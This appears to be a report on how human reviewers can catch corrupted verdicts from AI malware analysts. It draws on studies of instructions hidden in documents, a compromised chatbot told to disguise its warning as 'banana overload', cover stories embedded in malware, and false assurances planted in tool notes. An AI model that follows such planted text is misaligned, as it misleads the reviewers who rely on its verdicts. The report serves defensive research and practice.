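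Suspicion takes effort, and people may be unable to keep it up. In preliminary findings from Calhoun and colleagues' experiment with 370 people, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. In another of their experiments, people became more suspicious after a group discussion, especially when a member working for the researchers voiced suspicion. This shows that suspicion spreads within a group, which is useful only if the suspicion is correct.

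More suspicion does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 air force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle while a system monitored for cyberattacks. Greater suspicion was associated with slower and worse responses. The harder scenarios may have caused both the suspicion and the poorer responses, so this does not prove that suspicion worsened the responses.

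The officers' responses to false alarms were highly desirable in 95.3% of cases. The officers struggled when the monitor sent no alert during an attack. They grew suspicious and looked for more information, but took longer to respond, and the researchers classed 21.9% of the responses as over-reliance. For a reviewer, then, the absence of a warning is poor evidence that an analysis is sound.

### How far the results apply to professional reviewers

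None of the participants in the Li and EviLLM studies was reviewing malware. Professional reviewers expect hostile files, so they may suspect malicious intent sooner than someone choosing a job applicant. The EviLLM study offers slight support for this. Participants who said they had considered that the output might be malicious missed fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44, p = 0.04). But there were only 21 participants, the researchers examined several other correlations, and a second method gave a borderline result. Participants were also asked this question after the tasks, so noticing something odd may have changed their answers.

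A reviewer who expects a file to be hostile may still not expect the AI assistant to be compromised, and may trust it to have already dealt with the attacker's tricks. Most of the EviLLM participants had security training, yet 13 of the 21 said they rarely or never considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious.

The attacks also differ. Someone who writes malware usually controls the file, whereas the EviLLM attacker controlled the victim's account or browser. The HAT-Lab scenarios with instructions hidden in documents are closer to the malware case, but they used an older model, and current models may resist many of the same instructions. A cover story like the one in the ALIBI experiment might be harder to notice than any of these attacks, because it does not have to make the AI do anything unusual.

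How often attacks occur probably matters most. Li's participants faced an attack in every task, but a reviewer may see hundreds of uncorrupted reports before a corrupted one. That could make reviewers worse at noticing attacks than these participants, even though their training should make them better. The published rates are therefore a poor estimate of how a centre's own reviewers would score, though they do give the centre good reason to test them.

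### What makes a warning work

A warning seems to work best if it interrupts the reviewer, names the doubtful item and offers an easy way to check it. No experiment has tested these three features separately, but several results suggest that they help.

Smith and colleagues first tried a panel beside the chat that listed every manipulative tactic the assistant had used. The panel was always visible, but the 12 people in their pilot study rarely used it and described the amount of information as overwhelming. The final version interrupted the user once, after the assistant's third reply. It then put a small label under each manipulative reply, and clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed an explanation.

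The researchers tested this version with 488 people and measured how far participants' beliefs moved towards the assistant's hidden goal on a 100-point scale. The average shift was 15.3 points without the warnings and 3.3 with them, a reduction of 78%. The warnings had less effect on whether people intended to follow the advice than on how they judged the assistant's motives.

This result depends on warnings that were almost certainly more accurate than any real product could provide. The interface took its labels from the assistant's own plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use. A language model that had to identify the tactics from the conversation alone hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no honest assistant, so it does not show how much good advice people would reject after a false warning.

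The evidence for a cheap check comes from differences between the HAT-Lab scenarios:

| Task | Noticed with a notice at the start | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Trip planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues suggest that people could easily check a letter or a search result once the alert had stopped them, whereas checking an itinerary or whether an email was authentic took more work. Only about 20 people per task saw the alert, and the researchers proposed this account after seeing the results, but it fits the earlier finding that explanations help most when they are easy to check.

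In malware review, an alert with all three features could withhold a benign verdict and show that the verdict relies on the phrase "enterprise backup agent", which no function in the program uses. It would also link to the function that sends files to an outside server, so the reviewer could check within minutes whether the backup explanation is correct.

The alert should come from software that the attacker cannot influence through the AI analyst. Ryu and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes wrote the flawed code they wanted but warned the user about it. They then added an instruction to replace the words "SQL injection" with "banana overload". The warning still appeared, but few users would have understood it.

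Warnings can also reassure people too much. In the HAT-Lab study, participants who missed an attack despite the reminders or alerts often trusted AI more afterward, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. An interface should therefore state which checks it has run, so that reviewers do not assume a result is safe just because no warning appeared.

### Training by exposure

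Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can experience an attack without real consequences. Among participants who had noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert, over 90% said they would be more cautious with AI agents in future.

That figure is based on what people said at the end of a session lasting about 40 minutes, after the questionnaires had begun to reveal the attacks. The researchers did not test the participants again, so there is no evidence yet that the experience helps anyone detect the next attack. The figure also excludes the people who noticed nothing, who presumably need the training most.

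Training could also make reviewers too sceptical of the AI. A good test would therefore give trained and untrained reviewers a mix of manipulated and ordinary cases some weeks after the training, and count both the attacks they caught and the sound verdicts they rejected. A centre could get similar evidence by planting test cases in its normal queue. Until such tests have been done, simulated attacks are a reasonable way to show reviewers what a compromised analysis looks like, but a centre should not drop any other check because its staff have completed the exercise.

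## Checking a conclusion against evidence the attacker does not control

A reviewer who notices nothing wrong with the AI analyst can still catch a corrupted conclusion by checking it against evidence the attacker could not have written. This check also catches ordinary errors.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the AI's report into separate claims.
2. Trace each claim to the material it came from.
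3. Mark whether the attacker could have written that material.
4. Write down at least one rival explanation of the evidence.
5. Choose the check on which the explanations differ most.
6. Run the check.
7. Record the decision and what would reverse it.

The reviewer should already have recorded their own provisional view. Steps 4 to 6 are the cycle of hypothesis and test that expert reverse engineers use, and steps 2 and 3 add the question of who wrote the evidence. The experiments below support individual steps, but none tested the whole procedure.

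### Splitting the report into claims

In an invented example of the procedure, an AI analyst examines a program from an office computer and calls it benign with 93% confidence. According to its report, the program is the monitoring agent of a security company, Norvale. The program captures the screen for remote support, starts with Windows and contacts only Norvale's servers, and no antivirus engine detects it.

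| Claim | Where it came from | Could the attacker have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| The file is Norvale's agent | The product name and other text in the file | Yes, at almost no cost |
| It captures the screen and starts with Windows | Imported functions and decompiled code | Yes, but an attacker has little reason to invent suspicious behaviour |
| The captures are for remote support | A description in the file | Yes |
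| It contacts only Norvale's servers | Web addresses in the file (nobody ran the program) | Yes |
| No antivirus engine detects it | Scan results from outside | No, but the attacker can alter the file until the engines miss it |

The reviewer had to split the phrase "captures the screen for remote support" into two claims, because the code shows the screen capture but only the file's own description gives its purpose. Setting aside what the attacker could have written freely, the reviewer knows only that the program captures the screen, starts automatically and has passed an antivirus scan. This supports a benign verdict much less strongly than the original report seemed to.

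If the reviewer can't trace a claim to any material, they should treat it as unsupported. A claim traced to a true source can still mislead. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 models interpreted a feed of evidence. Its main finding is that true evidence can be used to manipulate what language-model agents believe. An attacker could do something similar by packing a genuine Norvale component alongside malicious code. Everything the AI reported about the component would be true, so the reviewer also has to ask what the rest of the file does.

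### Why assurances need checking first

Reviewers should usually check assurances (claims that something is safe, such as "the program contacts only Norvale's servers") before warnings (claims that something may be wrong), because a benign verdict depends on the assurances and AI systems seem to accept them too readily.

*Trusting the Tool* provides the best evidence on how AI systems treat the two. The researchers collected functions from open-source programs, each in two versions, one with a known security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Language models judged whether each function was vulnerable, using notes from static-analysis software. Some notes were true, and others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing check as missing. The models had the code, so they could have tested every note against it.

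One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true, but only 64% when they contained false assurances about the same operations. False warnings did not reduce its accuracy on the repaired functions. It correctly cleared 79% of them with false warnings, compared with 67% with true notes. Its answers suggest that after a warning it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it, whereas after an assurance it stopped looking. It openly disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false warnings and 28% of its answers to false assurances.

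The researchers then registered a prediction and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances raised the share of flawed functions that the models called safe by 11 percentage points, and false warnings lowered the share of repaired functions that they called vulnerable by 6 points. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, but Kimi K2.6, which called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained, was almost unaffected.

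The models could often have caught the false assurances. When the researchers asked the DeepSeek model only to check each note against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. In another test, they ran this check as a separate step and told the model which notes contradicted the code before it gave a verdict. On new functions, this raised the share of flaws it detected despite false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's detection rate rose half as much, which could have been chance.

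Simpler remedies were less reliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a fresh set, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each false note did not help, even though the line contradicted the note.

A reviewer can copy the separate check by turning each assurance into a question and answering it from the code or an outside source before returning to the verdict. However, the separate check rejected 45% of the true warnings, so an AI should not be able to dismiss a warning without a person seeing the reason.

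The study tested models from four Chinese companies on short, isolated functions, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. Other models may behave differently. No human reviewers took part.

### Choosing a check that separates the explanations

Evidence can fit the AI's explanation and a rival explanation equally well. In the Norvale case, the file could be malware posing as the agent, or it could be the real agent, installed by an intruder who uses its support features to watch the victim. The second possibility is easy to overlook because every statement about the program itself might be true.

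Before running anything, the reviewer writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Possible check | Real agent, installed by the company | Malware posing as the agent | Real agent, installed by an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for Norvale's name in the file | Present | Present | Present |
| Check for Norvale's digital signature | Valid | Usually missing | Valid |
| Ask the IT department whether it installed this copy | Yes | No | No |
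| Find the customer account that receives the data | The company's | None at Norvale | The intruder's |

Looking for the name is useless because all three explanations predict the same result. The reviewer should check the signature, which separates malware from the real agent, and the IT department's own records, which can show who installed the agent. Both checks are quick, and the reviewer should not close the case on a valid signature alone, because it can't show who installed the agent.

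Writing the predictions first makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. If the reviewer has noted that the real agent should have a signature and it is missing, they can still consider an innocent reason, such as a test version, but they need evidence for it.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The table of predictions resembles one used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency developed for intelligence analysts. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes the method's eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, rates how well each item fits each explanation, and removes items that fit all of them. The analyst then draws a tentative conclusion, preferring the explanation with the least evidence against it, rechecks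 the most important evidence, reports how likely each explanation is, and notes future events that would show the conclusion was wrong.

An experiment by Robert Folker in 2000, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2006), favoured more structured methods of intelligence analysis. Later experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) itself have mostly been disappointing.

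In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH or any approach they liked. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, on a scale where random answers would score 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

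ACH did help the analysts judge which facts were useful. Their usefulness ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But they apparently failed to use that knowledge to estimate probabilities more accurately, and the scoring rule may be one reason. ACH ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ones are added up. Mandel and colleagues point out that an explanation rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, despite having far more evidence in its favour.

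Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people in Canada uncertain evidence, including reports from informants of varying reliability, and asked them to judge whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. Using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make their judgements more consistent. Participants who used ACH also tended to treat uninformative evidence as support for whichever explanation it mentioned.

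In the most recent trial, Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses and assess an allegation of abuse. ACH had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they emphasised. The comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the trial suggests only that ACH's formal table and scoring add little for people who already do so.

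None of these trials involved malware, and Mandel's participants were told to assume that all the man's answers were truthful, an assumption a malware reviewer can never make. An attacker could exploit the scoring rule by planting one item that seems to contradict the true explanation. ACH users did better at recognising useful evidence, which supports using a table to choose which check to run, but not adding up its scores to reach a verdict.

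### How far one result should change the verdict

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence given malicious) ÷ P(evidence given benign)

P means probability. A ratio above 1 favours malice, a ratio below 1 favours a benign explanation, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. To use the ratio, the reviewer needs a prior, which is the probability of malice before the check. They convert it to odds and multiply:

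odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of the files that appear to be Norvale's agent are malicious, and that Norvale's signature is missing from 90% of the malicious files and 1% of the benign ones. A missing signature is then 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90 times as likely on a malicious file as on a benign one. Before the check, the odds that a file is malicious are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If the signature is missing, multiplying those odds by 90 gives about 4.7, so the probability that the file is malicious is 4.7 ÷ 5.7, or about 83%.

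The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of files. Of 2,000 such files, 100 are malicious and 1,900 are benign. The signature is missing from 90 of the malicious files and 19 of the benign ones, so 90 of the 109 unsigned files are malicious. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which training with diagrams of this kind made intelligence analysts more consistent. The share who always chose the explanation they had rated as more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

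A string naming the vendor has a ratio near 1, because malware posing as the product contains it about as often as the real product does. Finding the string therefore leaves the probability that the file is malicious at about 5%, however prominently the AI's report displays it. A valid signature lowers that probability to about 0.5% on the same invented figures, since 10 of the 1,891 signed files would be malicious.

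The accuracy of the answer depends on the figures. If Norvale also distributed unsigned test versions, and 10% of the benign files lacked a signature, the ratio would fall to 9 and the probability of malice to about 32%. With the original ratio but a prior of 1%, the probability would be about 48%. A reviewer who doesn't know the true figures should repeat the calculation with a cautious set and a less cautious set. If the two results lead to different decisions, the case needs another check.

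The ratio can also change as attackers adapt. A file detail that distinguishes malware from real products today stops doing so once attackers copy it. Evidence stays useful longer when it is hard to fake, such as a signature that requires the vendor's secret key.

Reviewers can multiply the ratios of several checks only if the results are independent within each explanation. A product name, a version number and a copyright notice are usually not independent, because an attacker who copies one will copy all three. Suppose a reviewer thinks each is three times as likely in a benign file as in a malicious one. Treating them as separate evidence would lower the probability of malice from 5% to about 0.2%, while counting them once would lower it only to 1.7%. Karvetski and Mandel cite another experiment in which ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as independent, and did so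 even more when the overlap was more obvious.

In the Norvale case, the signature is missing, and the reviewer next runs the file in isolation. They estimate that malware would contact a server outside Norvale's published list in 60% of such runs, and a harmless file in 5%. If the file contacts such a server, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the probability of malice rises from 83% to about 98%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, and the probability falls only to about 67%, because malware would also make no such contact in an estimated 40% of runs.

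### What each check can establish

The costs below are rough estimates for a single case.

| Check | Cost | What a successful result establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Seconds | Someone with the vendor's key signed this exact file | An attacker may have stolen the key, or may be misusing a genuine program |
| Running the file in isolation | Minutes to hours | What the program did under those conditions | Malware may detect the test or wait until it ends |
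| Reproducing a reported vulnerability | Hours or days of expert work | The flaw exists in the version tested | The flaw may be harmless in practice |
| Machine-checked proof | Usually high, and often requires source code | The program has the stated property under the stated assumptions | The property or assumptions may leave out the harmful behaviour |
| Second AI model | Seconds to minutes | Another model reached the same conclusion | It may share the first model's weakness |
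| Blind second human | Minutes to hours of skilled work | Another person reached the same conclusion independently | Both people may have seen the same misleading evidence |

To sign a program, the vendor computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The reviewer's computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. Any change to the signed contents makes the check fail. A certificate links the public key to a company's name, so the reviewer also has to confirm that the name is the expected one. They should get the expected name from a known copy of the product or from the vendor, never from the suspicious file.

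Attackers have defeated signatures in several ways. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it, so the signature was genuine. Software that verifies signatures can also have flaws. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software lists several in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, including one that allowed forged certificates. It also lists three serious flaws in the antivirus scanner ClamAV, which is a good reason to isolate the tools that open hostile files.

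A signature check and a test run are still among the best responses to a cover story. Choi and colleagues did not design the ALIBI attack to defeat either. If an AI agent carries out the test run, the reviewer should read the exact commands first. Apvrille and Nakov prefer a tool that lets the user see and edit each command, because with some others the user can only give general permission to use a function. An unsuitable command can be dangerous or produce a meaningless result.

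A machine-checked proof is the strongest check for a narrow claim. A person or an AI states a property precisely, such as "this function never writes outside its own memory", and software verifies every step of the proof. The proof covers every input included in the statement, whereas a test run covers only one set of conditions. But "this program is not malicious" is too vague to prove. The real Norvale agent could be proved memory-safe and still send screen captures to an intruder. Proofs are therefore more useful for checking an AI's claims about an organisation's own code than for judging an unknown file.

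### Human checks of AI-reported vulnerabilities

When an AI reports a vulnerability, a person can check the report by trying to trigger it. Anthropic's dashboard is the largest public record of such checks. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had reported 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each issue and assessing whether it was a real flaw, and had confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The software's maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws reported to them.

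The 94.2% figure doesn't describe the other 31,590 reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) cites a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the reviewed reports in an earlier set of these figures were probably not a random sample. Anthropic prioritises serious flaws, and the best candidates may have gone to reviewers first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total also includes flaws that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

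A real flaw can also be much less serious than the AI rated it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings its model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but that only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Help Net Security reports that the model rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, and that outside assessors and the software's maintainers upheld only one of those eight ratings. In one case, the model found a real problem in Temporal Server's code but did not account for how people deploy the software. The maintainers lowered the rating from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

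Reviewers should therefore check separately whether a flaw exists and how severe it is. Reproducing the problem settles whether it exists. Judging its severity usually requires someone who knows the software and how its users run it. After sending 112 reports to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Anthropic acknowledged that a lack of knowledge about a codebase can lead to false alarms.

Checking conclusions this way takes time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that until recently, AI-generated reports were known mainly for being plausible but wrong. They took almost no effort to produce but a lot to check. Mozilla found the newer reports much better, but Anthropic still says independent human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

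All these figures concern warnings. Reproducing a flaw can prove that it exists, but failing to reproduce one doesn't prove that the code is safe. The dashboard doesn't count the flaws in code that Claude examined and passed. So a 94% success rate for an AI's warnings doesn't justify accepting 94% of its benign verdicts.

### A second model or a second person

Running a second model costs little, so many teams will want to try it first. It can catch random mistakes, and a disagreement between the models is a good reason to look closer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models that read the same planted description are likely to make related errors. In *Trusting the Tool*, most of the eleven model configurations gave false assurances more weight than false warnings, even though they came from four different companies.

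The second model is more useful if its task differs from the first model's. The reviewer can remove the first model's verdict and the file's descriptions of itself, then ask the second model what the code does with the captured images. The reviewer can also ask it to check one claim at a time, which worked as a separate step for the DeepSeek model. A general question such as "Do you agree that this file is benign?" can lead the second model to repeat the first answer.

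A second person provides a more independent check if they know neither the AI's verdict nor the first reviewer's. Knowing which answer someone wants may also affect which evidence a reviewer emphasises. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants who believed the defence had hired them emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those who believed they had been hired on behalf of the accuser, although the two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly. A manager should therefore not introduce a case as "probably another false alarm".

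Adding one or two people may be enough. When Mandel and colleagues combined analysts' independent estimates, two people did better than one more often than chance would explain, and three did better than two. Adding a fourth or fifth made no detectable difference to how often the error fell. Much of the improvement came from averaging, which also made random answers less extreme. But the analysts' combined estimates also ranked the four possibilities more accurately, and combining random answers did not improve the ranking.

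Security reviewers usually have to choose an action, so comparing their reasons is more important than averaging their probabilities. If one person thinks the Norvale file is genuine and another thinks it is malware, they should find the fact they disagree about and choose a check that would settle it. They should also gather their evidence separately where possible, because two people who both read the functions the AI selected could miss the same malicious code.

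### Recording what would reverse the decision

The last step is to write down the decision, the evidence behind it and what would change it. For the Norvale file, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Treat the file as malicious and isolate the computer |
| Evidence outside the attacker's control | Norvale's signature is missing, and the IT department has no record of installing this copy |
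| Evidence from a test run | The program sent screen captures to a server outside Norvale's published list |
| Evidence set aside | The product name, the description and the web addresses in the file |
| What would reverse the decision | Norvale confirms that it issued this exact file as a test version and that the server belongs to it |
| Who will check | The reviewer, using the contact details in the company's contract with Norvale |

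The source of the contact details matters because an attacker could put a false support address in the file and answer the enquiry themselves. The reviewer should also send Norvale the file's fingerprint, since a truthful confirmation that the company makes a monitoring agent would not show that it made this file.

A decision to clear a file needs the same kind of entry. If the signature had been valid and the IT department had installed the agent, the reviewer could have cleared the file and recorded that the case should be reopened if Norvale reports a stolen key or the agent starts sending data to another customer's account. A condition like "new evidence of malicious activity" would be too vague, because nobody would know what to look for.

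## Deciding how far to trust an analyst that attackers can target

Checks like those in the Norvale case take too long to repeat for every file, so reviewers accept many of an AI analyst's conclusions after a brief look or none at all. If an attacker can choose which files the AI gets wrong, its past accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to when this is safe.

### What calibrated trust means

Most research on trust in machines builds on Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that someone could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow trust. A reviewer who distrusts the AI may still accept its verdict because 200 more files are waiting.

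Both too much trust and too little can be costly. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, on the other hand, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can fail to match what a system can do:

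| Property of trust | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Trust matches the system's capability | A reviewer expects one benign verdict in 1,000 to be wrong, but the true figure is one in 100 |
| Resolution | Trust changes as much as capability does | The AI is far less accurate on packed files, but the reviewer trusts it only slightly less on them |
| Functional specificity | Each function of the system earns its own trust | The reviewer trusts the AI's summaries because its verdicts are usually right |
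| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes over time and between situations | The reviewer relies on last year's results after the vendor has replaced the model |

When one model does several jobs, it is easy to forget that being reliable at one doesn't make it reliable at the others. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, asked Google security analysts to compare human and AI summaries of 50 real incidents. The model had the full investigation notes, but the analysts found important omissions in 35% of the comparisons and factual errors in 42%. When analysts edited the AI's drafts, two colleagues preferred the results to the original human summaries 77% of the time. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old, so these error rates are out of date, but testing it only on verdicts would not have shown how well it wrote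 summaries.

Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trust: how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Past performance is the weakest ground when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker can change the kind of files the AI receives. Knowing how the system works, for example that it reads product descriptions written by the file's author, remains useful when the files change.

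Hiring naturally suspicious reviewers may not help. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They offer the possible explanation that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong guide

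In a hypothetical example, an AI analyst examines 10,000 files, of which 500 are malicious. It never flags a harmless file, but it misses 4% of ordinary malicious files and 86% of those with a cover story. The 86% is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in the ALIBI experiment, and the other figures are invented.

| Malicious files with a cover story | Malicious files missed | Malware detected | Benign verdicts that are right |
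|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 61 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 430 | 14% | 95.7% |

In the middle row, the AI misses 18 of the 450 ordinary malicious files and 43 of the 50 with a cover story. The misses have tripled, but the accuracy of benign verdicts has barely changed because most of them are for the 9,500 harmless files. Even in the last row, where the AI misses nearly all the malware, more than 95% of its benign verdicts are correct.

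If *s* is the share of malicious files that carry a cover story, then

miss rate = 0.04 × (1 − *s*) + 0.86 × *s*

Attackers choose *s*. If they learn that cover stories work, they can use more of them next week, and the miss rate will rise even if the AI stays the same. Last month's accuracy figure may therefore not apply to new files, even if it was correct for last month's.

A reviewer can do better by setting trust separately for each type of case. Suppose that 100 of the harmless files also contain text describing them as security products, as real security products do, and that 50 malicious files carry a cover story of that kind. The benign verdicts then divide as follows:

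| Type of file | Benign verdicts | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself as a security product | 143 | 43 | 30% |
| All others | 9,418 | 18 | 0.2% |

Someone who treated every benign verdict as 99.4% reliable would trust the AI far too much on the self-described security products and slightly too little on everything else.

How far to trust the AI should also depend on what the attacker would gain. An attacker may not bother to write a cover story for malware sent to thousands of home computers, but may spend days on one file meant for a company's payroll server. If 1% of the malicious files on ordinary laptops and 50% of those on the server carried a cover story, the same AI would miss about 5% of the malware on the laptops and 45% on the server.

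A miss on the server would also cost more. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for the probability of malice at which a closer look becomes worthwhile:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The self-described security products, at 30%, are well above it, and the other files, at 0.2%, are far below. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and even the other files need a closer look. Nobody knows exactly how the harms compare, but even a rough estimate shows that one level of trust cannot suit both a test laptop and a payroll server.

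### Measuring whether people rely on an AI appropriately

Researchers usually measure reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's answer, and then asking for a final one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that separate good reliance from bad:

relative AI reliance = times a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

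relative self-reliance = times a person kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

By these measures, the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues had a relative AI reliance of 64% (110 of 171 cases) and a relative self-reliance of 65% (31 of 48).

A single measure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 files, and the AI is right about 90 of them. A reviewer who always defers to the AI will be right on 90% of these files and have a relative AI reliance of 100%. But their relative self-reliance will be zero, so any attacker who can fool the AI will also get past the reviewer.

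Neither measure counts cases in which the person and the AI independently make the same mistake, such as believing the same cover story, because the two never disagree. A security centre should therefore also count how many malicious files its reviewers clear in the end.

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Attempts to improve it helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the review provides little evidence about how experienced security analysts would respond.

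### Confidence displays

The simplest way to influence how much people rely on an AI is to show them how confident it is. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts with a score of 90% are right. Cabitza's *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports that well-calibrated scores improved decision accuracy by 20% in an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles. However, no opponent had designed the puzzles to fool the AI.

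This kind of help may work mainly when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

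Chowdhury and Tanvir studied confidence displays for security alerts. With their proposed display, the number of attacks missed using one detection model fell from 27,400 to 77, but no people took part in the study. The researchers instead represented each display by a fixed rule, such as "escalate the alert if the probability of an attack is at least 50%". For the proposed display, they corrected the probabilities and lowered the cut-off to 9.1%.

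A lower cut-off catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and here false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The result does not show whether analysts who saw the new display would follow it. The rule's safeguard for uncertain alerts applied only to probabilities between 45% and 55%. It could never change a decision, because the 9.1% cut-off already escalated all of those alerts. The study with 40 human participants that Chowdhury and Tanvir describe is only a plan.

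A confidence score that is well calibrated on average can still mislead a reviewer when attackers are involved. In the 10,000-file example with 50 cover stories, an AI that attached 99.4% confidence to every benign verdict would be perfectly calibrated across the queue but still wrong about 30% of the self-described security products. Buyers of an AI analyst should ask the vendor which files it used to check the confidence scores, and whether any came from people trying to fool the model.

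### Explanation styles

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explaining an AI's recommendation to people sorting security alerts. The participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, each judged 16 alerts, four with each style. One style, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

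| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The study had real people do a realistic task, but it had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any style of explanation was better than none. It also doesn't give separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so relative self-reliance can't be calculated. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A higher score means people trusted the system more, which is good only if the system was trustworthy.

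Studies outside security suggest that explanations mostly help people accept correct advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance by an estimated 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain.

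Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's confidence rose only after they saw the AI's explanation, but they were no more accurate than when they had seen only its prediction. Security analysts may be influenced in the same way. In the survey and interviews reported in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), they were willing to accept output from less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

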